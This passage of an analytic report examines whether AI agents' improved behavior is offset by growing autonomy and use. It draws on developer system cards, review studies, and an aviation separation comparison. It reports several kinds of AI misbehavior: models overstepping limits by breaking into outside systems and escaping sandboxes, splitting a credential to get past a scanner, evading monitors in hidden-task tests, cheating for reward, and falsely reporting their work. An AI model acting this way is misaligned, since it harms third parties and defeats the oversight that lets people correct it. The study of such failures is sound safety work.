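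Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells the agent, and an agent that runs for hours without stopping does more paid work. According to the announcement, auto mode users on Anthropic's business plans ship about 25% more code changes, though the people who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called manual approval "a safe default" but said it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. By August, Anthropic was presenting manual approval as the less safe option. Its test of human approval could justify the change, but an outside team without a product to sell should repeat the test, preferably with developers working on their own code.

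### Code review under a doubled target

People can also check an agent's work after it has finished. In most software companies, a programmer submits changes as a "pull request", which colleagues review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

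By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

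Because volume tripled, these percentages understate how much code escaped human attention. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Before | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | × 3.1 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | × 1.7 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 | × 2.9 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | × 9 |

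People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so human oversight grew in absolute terms, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

So far, this has not caused an obvious fall in quality. He and colleagues counted reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, as a rough sign of faulty code. They estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 80% more pull requests and 40% more reverts, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth. However, counting reverts misses many problems, including security flaws nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

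Each of the company's reviewers had twice as many pull requests to review, so time spent on one left less for the others. That could lead them to check the AI less even if they trusted it no more than before. In the checking rule p · d · L > c, the heavier workload raises c, which can stop people from checking even if p has not changed.

### Agents from other companies

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has moved in the same direction. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which software reviews requests that would otherwise go to the user. In this mode, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. Within about a week of its public release, the mode accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app.

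The new mode replaced a manual mode that already left most actions unchecked. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 took place inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720, while the new mode interrupted the user for three. These figures, like Anthropic's, come from the company that sells the agent.

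GitHub's Copilot CLI and the code editor Cursor also have settings that grant permission for a whole session or skip approval entirely, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that automatic approval had contributed in 80 of them. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do to the files. One can't calculate how much automatic approval increases the risk without knowing how many sessions used it and had no damage.

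The broadest evidence on users' reasons comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents from several companies and then surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The sample was small and people may overstate their own care, but the answers suggest that users relax more about some actions than others.

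### Why do people give agents more autonomy?

The evidence so far shows that agents are getting more autonomy and that people approve fewer of their individual actions, but it does not show that better behavior is the reason. None of these studies tracked both how often a model misbehaved and how much autonomy its users gave it.

Trust seems to make people more willing to give agents permission. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. Two interviewees said they became more willing as they got to know a particular agent or model. But larger shares of respondents cited an isolated environment (82.2%) and a clear limit on what the agent could access (81.3%). Both reduce the damage a mistake can do, so people may grant an agent more autonomy even if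 it fails just as often.

Convenience is at least as plausible a motive. Many users in the file-damage reports had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with prompts leads Codex users to turn off all restrictions or write overly broad rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that began with "python", which can run almost anything. One of Salerno's interviewees said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". People with these motives would want to give an agent more autonomy even if it had not improved.

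Capability is harder to separate from good behavior, because a new model usually improves both. Anthropic observed that its longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when it released new models, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. This is equally evidence against better behavior as the cause, but it is weak evidence in both cases, since users may take weeks to try a new model and longer to change their habits.

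He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each model release had increased output, but their method was picking up the general growth in use. When they tested it on an imaginary release in August 2025, a month without a real one, the imaginary release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The kind of work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Experts got more than twice as many actions per prompt as novices, but the difference was only about 40% after adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model. A shift toward larger tasks or more expert users could therefore raise autonomy even if users trusted the agent no more than before.

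Price is the least studied factor. The company that He and colleagues followed set no limit on AI spending, and its monthly Claude Code cost per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. This shows that heavy use is possible when developers do not pay for it, but not how much less they would use if they did. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the extra processing that auto mode requires, which removed one small reason to prefer manual approval.

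Since August 2026, the product default has probably had more influence than users' own judgment on how much autonomy they give Claude Code. New users now start in auto mode without choosing it. Good behavior could still be an indirect cause if companies change their defaults when they think their systems are safe enough. In that case, developers would be responding to the safety gain, and users would be going along with the developers' choice.

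The clearest example of greater safety leading to more use involves a safeguard, auto mode, rather than the model itself. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to turn the prompts off. With auto mode, Nuro now runs research agents overnight. This is a single case from a customer story that Anthropic published to promote the product, but it suggests that adding a safeguard can lead an organization to allow work it had previously ruled out.

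### A comparison that could separate the causes

An experiment would have to vary only the agent's behavior. Researchers could randomly give developers one of two agents with the same capability, speed, price and default settings, one of which oversteps its instructions half as often as the other. They would then record how often developers turn on auto-approval, how many planted dangerous commands they stop, and how many risky tasks they hand over. If developers with the better-behaved agent checked less or delegated more, its behavior would be the cause.

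Dell'Acqua ran a similar experiment with recruiters, but he varied the AI's accuracy, which he disclosed, rather than whether it overstepped its instructions. People might not notice by themselves that one coding agent oversteps less often than another. If one agent oversteps in 0.2% of actions and the other in 0.1%, after 500 actions 37% of people with the worse agent and 61% of those with the better one will have seen no failure. Most people would need months of use to tell the two apart. The experimenters should therefore tell some participants the true rates, to separate what people learn from experience from what they learn from published figures.

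It should also vary the default, so that half the people using each agent start with manual approval on and half start with it off. This would show whether a realistic improvement in behavior changes how much autonomy people give the agent as much as changing the default does.

Anthropic may already have the data to answer part of this question. When auto mode became the default for its Team plan on August 14, Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Both groups could use the same models, so a jump in autonomy among Team customers alone would be an effect of the default. Anthropic could also check whether users who have just seen an agent do something harmful return to manual approval more often than similar users who have not. If they do, the agent's behavior affects how much autonomy users give it.

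## Is the total harm from AI misbehavior falling?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports that staff found it more reliable and better aligned than earlier models. They therefore came to use it quite broadly, often with more access to tools and less human involvement than before. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on nearly every measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

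Anthropic explains this by comparing models to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put her clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote and dangerous places. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, which raises L. It often works in ways an ordinary user finds hard to follow, which lowers d. People also have an incentive to watch it less closely, because it can usually work well with more autonomy and more powerful access, and this lowers d further.

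These reasons are all about capability. Clients hire the guide mainly for her skill, and the comparison does not show how many would decline to hire her if she were equally skilled but less careful. The word "accordingly" is better evidence of a response to safety, but it refers to reliability as well as alignment, and a model can be reliable simply because it is good at the work.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day, rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Greater capability and wider use might have raised the risk even more without the better alignment, so the higher rating does not mean that the offset was above 100%.

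### A few dozen incidents and a very small rate

In Anthropic's tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behavior related to deception also fell by more than half. But when outside testers started the model partway through a conversation in which it had apparently already sabotaged a safeguard, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

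Anthropic also recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model. In one, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website. Nearly all the incidents, including the worst, involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response.

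The final version therefore looks safer than it would from the count alone. But even the earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than their predecessor, Opus 4.6, so the worst incidents still came from better-behaved models. Anthropic had also improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6, which may explain some of the apparent increase.

Automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need many of them to finish a task. The published ceilings allow for quite large numbers:

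| Behavior | Share of completions | Per million completions | Per billion completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions | Under 0.01% | Up to 100 | Up to 100,000 |
| Clearly dishonest behavior | Under 0.0002% | Up to 2 | Up to 2,000 |
| Unauthorized data transfer | Under 0.0002% | Up to 2 | Up to 2,000 |

If a task takes 100 completions and failures are independent, up to 1% of tasks would include an attempt to get around a restriction. Most of these attempts would probably do little harm, since those Anthropic detected were often ineffective and never subtle. Anthropic does not give the number of completions behind its percentages, so outsiders cannot convert the percentages into counts or the few dozen significant incidents into a rate.

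### Misbehavior rates across models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares several generations of Claude. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Most of the card's figures come from training, where automated classifiers looked for particular kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic also tested three models in a simulation based on a real intrusion by Mythos 5. The table also includes OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

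| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: false reports about its own work, on the same training tasks | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) | 0.31 |
| Claude: cheating that earned a reward in coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% (Opus 4.6 through Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) | 0.14 to 0.5 |
| Claude: severely harmful action in the simulated intrusion | About 80% (Mythos 5) | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) | 0.38 |
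| GPT: flags for higher-severity misalignment in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | About 0.5 |

Two developers report substantial falls, but neither set of figures comes from customers' everyday use. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use comes closer. It found that models got around restrictions at a rate of at most 0.01% in both April and September, so the true rate could have fallen, risen or stayed level. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 probably gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did.

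Misbehavior also does not fall with every release. In about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, which had come out less than six weeks before Mythos 5.1.

A model's average failure rate can rise even as it improves on every old task, because people give it new ones. On a fixed set of older training tasks, every Claude model that Anthropic compared searched for or used credentials it should not have in less than 0.01% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Over its full range of training tasks, including newer ones, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.43%, counting attempts that it abandoned.

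The failure rate also depends on the attacker. In coding tests with no extra protection, one automated attacker's hidden instructions succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9% of attempts, while a stronger attacker's succeeded in 57%. Both attackers had practiced on the test tasks, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through an older model that answers when a safety filter flags a request. Customers therefore face the failure rate of the whole product, which may be higher than that of its newest model.

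Tests may also make models look safer than they are. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic also reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but the most worrying behavior appeared only afterward. The reviewers had too little time and too few long sessions to see rare failures.

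### How much has use grown?

There is much less public information about exposure, but the software company with the doubled output target provides two rough measures. Its developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, and its monthly Claude Code spending per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months.

Neither pull requests nor spending measures how many actions agents take. A pull request may contain ten lines of code or a thousand, and spending also rises when developers choose more expensive models. A company that set no limit on AI spending may also have increased its use faster than most, but its figures leave out people elsewhere who started using agents for the first time. The number of Claude Code users, for example, doubled within weeks in early 2026.

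Use has also grown quickly inside Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by early April the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. "Exposure" here means vulnerability to attack, including the theft of its models, so it is broader than N. But one reason was that staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older methods of access control and monitoring could not handle.

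Training had a similar problem. Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, faster than it could check them. Software flagged possible faults, but people had to decide on each one and couldn't fix faults as fast as they accumulated. During a month-long freeze on changes, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic believes that faulty environments contribute heavily to misbehavior, because a model that earns rewards by cheating can learn to pursue success by harmful means. Growth that outpaces checking can therefore raise p as well as lower d.

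### What gets caught, and how bad the rest is

Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring program noticing. It estimates that Mythos Preview would have succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor in use in April. Anthropic has since switched to a stronger monitoring model, but Mythos 5.1 still succeeded about as often when it reasoned in writing first (13.9%) and more often when it did not (22%). These tests measure ability, because researchers tell the model to evade detection. Anthropic has found no sign that its models do this over long periods in real use.

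Monitoring can also fail because of what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have caught three real intrusions by its models. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behavior, and the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The software behind auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the intrusion by Mythos 5 because the model had described the real internet as a simulation.

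None of these safeguards was running when the intrusions happened. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterward. Such reviews can help prevent later failures, but they detect a failure too late to stop it.

Even when staff notice a failure in time, they may not act on it. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI has said that one of its teams saw agents communicating without authorization as early as late May. The observation did not reach the people who might have understood its significance.

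Severity is the least known of the four factors, and no developer has published an average for it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took fewer reckless actions than earlier models. The largest group of related problems involved the model destroying its own work, which usually sets someone back a few hours. The most severe problems are break-ins to other organizations' computers.

An incident worse than any before it is weak evidence that average severity has risen. If one failure in a million is disastrous, there is about a 10% chance of at least one disaster among 100,000 failures and a 63% chance among a million. So the worst known case tends to get worse as use grows, even if the mix of failures stays the same.

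### A range for the number of uncaught failures

Multiplying these figures gives a range for how the number of uncaught failures has changed. The periods do not match exactly, and one of the figures is an assumption.

| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (N) | × 3 | × 20 | One company's pull requests; its spending per developer |
| Per-use failure rate (p) | × 0.14 | × 0.5 | Largest and smallest falls in the table of misbehavior rates |
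| Share not caught (1 − d) | × 0.5 | × 1.5 | Assumes that software lets half as many failures through as people did; Anthropic's hidden-task test |
| Uncaught failures | × 0.21 | × 15 | Product of the three |
| Severity (L) | Unknown | Unknown | |

The number of uncaught failures could have fallen by about four-fifths or risen fifteenfold. At the low end, an almost fivefold rise in average severity would return total harm to its starting level. At the high end, average severity would have to fall by 93% to keep total harm unchanged.

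The true figure could lie outside this range, since the growth figures come from a single company and most of the misbehavior rates come from training. If people and software catch the same share of failures as before, use has to grow between twofold and sevenfold to cancel the fall in p. Growth of more than twofold seems very likely, because both the number of users and the work per user have increased, and growth of more than sevenfold is plausible. The number of uncaught failures has therefore probably risen, but total harm also depends on L and could have risen or fallen.

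Even a clear rise would not show that better behavior caused it, since the studies of user autonomy did not isolate that effect.

### What the incident counts measure

Incident databases record real events instead of test results, but as with the AI Incident Database, their counts can rise just because news coverage increases. Some entries are not harms. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news, records the publication of a risk report. Counting such entries as harm would make a developer look more dangerous each time it disclosed a risk.

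The intrusions disclosed in 2026 are much better documented. OpenAI reported in July that its agents had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment during their attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own.

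The intrusions were more spread out in time than their disclosures. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside research group that was going to investigate. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden wave of intrusions in the summer, in large part because companies were looking for them then.

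The rate of serious misbehavior depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs of a model. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work and found nothing else as severe, which puts the rate at one serious run per 69 million transcripts. But six of the seven runs were among the roughly 141,000 transcripts covered by the first search, all from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. The rate in that group was one in 23,500, nearly 3,000 times as high. The lower rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has both a reason to attack something and a way to reach it.

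The larger search could also have missed harm that stayed within a closed network. Its first stage checked the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that this stage flagged.

There are good reasons not to generalize from these intrusions to ordinary use. One outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's evaluations, and each had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Claude was instructed to attack a target and told that it had no internet access. Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards used in customers' models to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes the same behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

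Misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. The UK institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was meant to be sealed. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller analysis it now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. In the Mythos 5 case, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that the model had published. When researchers replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

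Mistakes in setting up tests are also a normal part of using a technology. If one test environment in 10,000 contains such a mistake, a company that runs ten times as many environments will have ten times as many mistakes, unless it gets better at checking for them.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes a judgment of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the models in use that summer as very low but not fully negligible. Later ratings used similar words:

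| Date | Models | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Models in the August Risk Report | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The summary of Fable 5's system card originally gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on June 25. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The substantive change came in the August 14 Risk Report, which also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

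Anthropic says it raised the rating because the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Those incidents were new evidence, so The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws too sharp a contrast when it describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

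Anthropic raised the rating partly to correct an estimate that had been too confident. When it made the April rating, it did not know about at least one of the intrusions, which had happened months earlier. It could have raised the rating even if the actual risk was falling, so the increase does not show that the models became more dangerous between July and August.

The rating also does not measure total harm. Anthropic considers how likely a model is to attempt a seriously harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security, which correspond roughly to p and 1 − d. The rating leaves out the model's honest mistakes and people's deliberate misuse of it. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood an instruction adds to total harm without affecting the rating.

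### The case that a higher total matters little

Even if the total has risen, there are serious arguments against being very concerned. Most of what agents do is low-stakes, and only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. A programmer whose agent spoils a file can usually restore an earlier copy. Many attempts to get around restrictions also fail.

The benefits also grow with use. Suppose use rises fivefold while the failure rate falls by 69%, as the rate of Claude's false reports about its own work did. Total failures rise by 55%, but the AI does five times as much work. Few people would give up the extra work to avoid the extra failures, just as few would give up most of their driving to return to the number of road deaths in 1921.

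The strongest objection to calling any of this an offset is that severity may have risen only because models became more capable. Anthropic attributes the added risk from Mythos Preview to its capabilities and the new uses they make possible, and found no decline in its alignment. If staff would have given the same work to an equally capable but worse-behaved model, better alignment prevented harm without causing any. Greater capability can even reduce exposure. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at cyberattacks.

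Developers also learn from failures. After the intrusions, Anthropic added monitors that can block an action before it runs, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and set new rules for outside testers. If each serious incident leads to fixes like these, failures may become less frequent after a period with many disclosures.

These arguments work best for harm that falls on the user. A developer who lets an agent run all night gets the finished code and bears most of the harm if the agent spoils a file. The companies whose systems Claude entered got nothing from the evaluations and had no say in how closely anyone monitored the evaluations. Like the pedestrians in Peltzman's data, they can be worse off even when the users' gains exceed the total harm.

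The argument from low stakes also depends on how harm is distributed across failures. Suppose 9,999 failures out of 10,000 cost $10 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average cost is about $110, and the single large failure accounts for 91% of the total. Halving the number of small failures would reduce total harm by less than 5%, while doubling the number of large ones would nearly double it.

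## Who limits exposure: risk targets, restricted releases and pauses

A driver chooses her own speed, while an AI developer decides who may use a model, which tools it can access and whether to release it at all. Like a driver's choice of speed, these decisions can cancel out a safety gain, but an institution can also set a limit on the risk in advance. Air traffic control provides a well-documented example.

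### How aircraft came to fly closer together

From 1960, aircraft above about 29,000 feet had to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the distance required lower down, because barometric altimeters become less accurate with height. The *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes how countries halved that distance. Fuel shortages and growing traffic in the 1970s made the wide gap expensive. After years of studies, an ICAO panel concluded in 1988 that aircraft could hold their height accurately enough to fly 1,000 feet apart if they met a new equipment standard and someone monitored the results.

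The change began over the North Atlantic in March 1997 and increased the number of flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from seven to 13. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008), which covers Africa, calls the six extra levels the most cost-effective way to handle growing traffic. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, wanted to save fuel and time and make room for more aircraft. The authorities were therefore open about using a safety gain to increase exposure.

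They also set a ceiling, called the target level of safety, of 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from collisions caused by height-keeping errors. Countries had derived values between 1 and 10, mostly by projecting past accident rates forward to about 2000 and giving each cause of accidents a share of the total. Another approach was to work out how many years would pass between collisions at a given rate and adjust the rate until the interval seemed acceptable.

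The figure of 2.5 leaves out pilot and controller errors, emergencies and turbulence. These matter more after the change, because a 1,000-foot error now takes an aircraft to a level that others are using. The North Atlantic region therefore added an overall target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from any loss of vertical separation. Other regions also applied this target.

### A limit that tightens with traffic

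The technical target rests on three quantities, each with a maximum or reference value:

- An aircraft passes 2.5 others per hour flying in the opposite direction at the next level.
- The chance that two such aircraft are directly in line is 0.058.
- The chance that they have lost the 1,000 feet between them is 1.7 in 100 million.

Multiplied together, these give about 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours.

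If traffic in the same airspace doubles, each aircraft passes about twice as many others, so the risk per flight hour doubles. There are also twice as many flight hours, so expected accidents quadruple. A limit on risk per flight hour caps only the first of these increases. Once the risk reaches the limit, the authorities have to spread traffic out or make aircraft hold their height more accurately.

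The limit still allows total harm to grow in proportion to flight hours. ICAO counts a collision as two accidents, so a limit of 5 accidents per billion flight hours would allow one collision every four years at 100 million hours a year, and one every two years at 200 million.

The panel chose a high passing frequency to leave room for growth, and authorities have to review the actual figure every year. If aircraft hold their height much better than required, a region may allow more passings. ICAO urges great care with this, because new aircraft only have to meet the minimum standard and could use up the margin. More precise navigation can also use it up, because aircraft that follow their routes more exactly are more likely to be directly above one another when one drifts from its level.

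Nobody can verify such a low rate by waiting for accidents. It would take about 1.2 billion flight hours without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.5 per billion. Regional agencies instead measure small errors, which are far more common, and estimate the chance of a large one. For example, fewer than 2 in 1,000 height errors are allowed to exceed 300 feet, and fewer than 3.5 in a million are allowed to exceed 500 feet. Controllers report every deviation of at least 300 feet, whatever its cause. If the estimated risk exceeds the target, regional planners are expected to find out why and reduce it. A country can also withdraw an operator's approval to fly at the reduced separation.

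### What AI developers limit

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by capability. *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity because of what it can do, and that this level requires stronger safeguards. The threshold would be the same whether Astra took a million actions a month or a trillion.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also requires the company to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so the computing power it needs grows with use, but the required standard does not become stricter. If use doubles and the monitors catch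 the same share of failures, they miss twice as many.

The monitoring also takes time, and an agent could do a lot in the hour that may pass before its work is paused. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a control that stops research models within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give the order.

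In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. A binding pledge is the strictest possible limit on exposure, since it can prevent any use of a new model. Without one, a pause depends on what the company's leaders decide at the time. Anthropic's published risk rating comes closer to measuring expected harm than a capability threshold does, but a rating of "low" is too vague to show how much use could grow before the risk became too high.

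Both companies proposed wider rules at the end of November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques improves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

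| Limit | What it restricts | Does it tighten as use grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic target | Expected fatal accidents per flight hour | Yes, when traffic becomes denser |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Capability without stronger safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule | Unmonitored work with tools | No, though its cost rises |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Capability relative to people | No |
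| Amodei's proposal | Capability without matching safety | No |

None of the AI limits sets a maximum failure rate in everyday use or a maximum total expected harm. They mainly address severity, requiring better checking of more capable models because those models can do more damage. Altman and Brockman's limit could be relaxed as safety improves, which would be deliberate risk compensation, much like the extra flight levels, but without a numerical limit on the harm.

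Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI favors combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

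A limit could instead apply to the total number of failures. If a developer were allowed at most 10 serious uncaught failures a month, and its agents had one such failure per million actions, they could take 10 million actions a month. To take 100 million, they would have to fail a tenth as often, or the developer would have to catch more of the failures. The developer would also need to know the failure rate in real use, which developers do not yet publish.

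### OpenAI's long-running model

Discovering misbehavior can also lead a developer to reduce exposure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but during limited use by staff it also misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

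In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

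Persistence can make a model more dangerous even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of working, a model that stops after three tries has about a 3% chance of getting through, while one that makes 100 has about a 63% chance.

The disguised credential also shows why air traffic methods may not transfer well to AI. An altimeter does not respond to being monitored, so its small errors predict its large ones fairly well. A model that works around a check could still cause a large failure even though the records may show few small ones.

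OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, which did no damage only because the command timed out.

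OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account, and reported no serious circumvention since then. Use of the model partly recovered, with more checking than before. But the repairs did not make the company's other work safe. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

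### What stopped and what came back

After that intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed some of this work to resume fairly quickly under tighter controls. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for a month while it checked them for faults.

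On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and that they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed training on October 1. Later that month, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

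| What the developer held back | What happened afterward |
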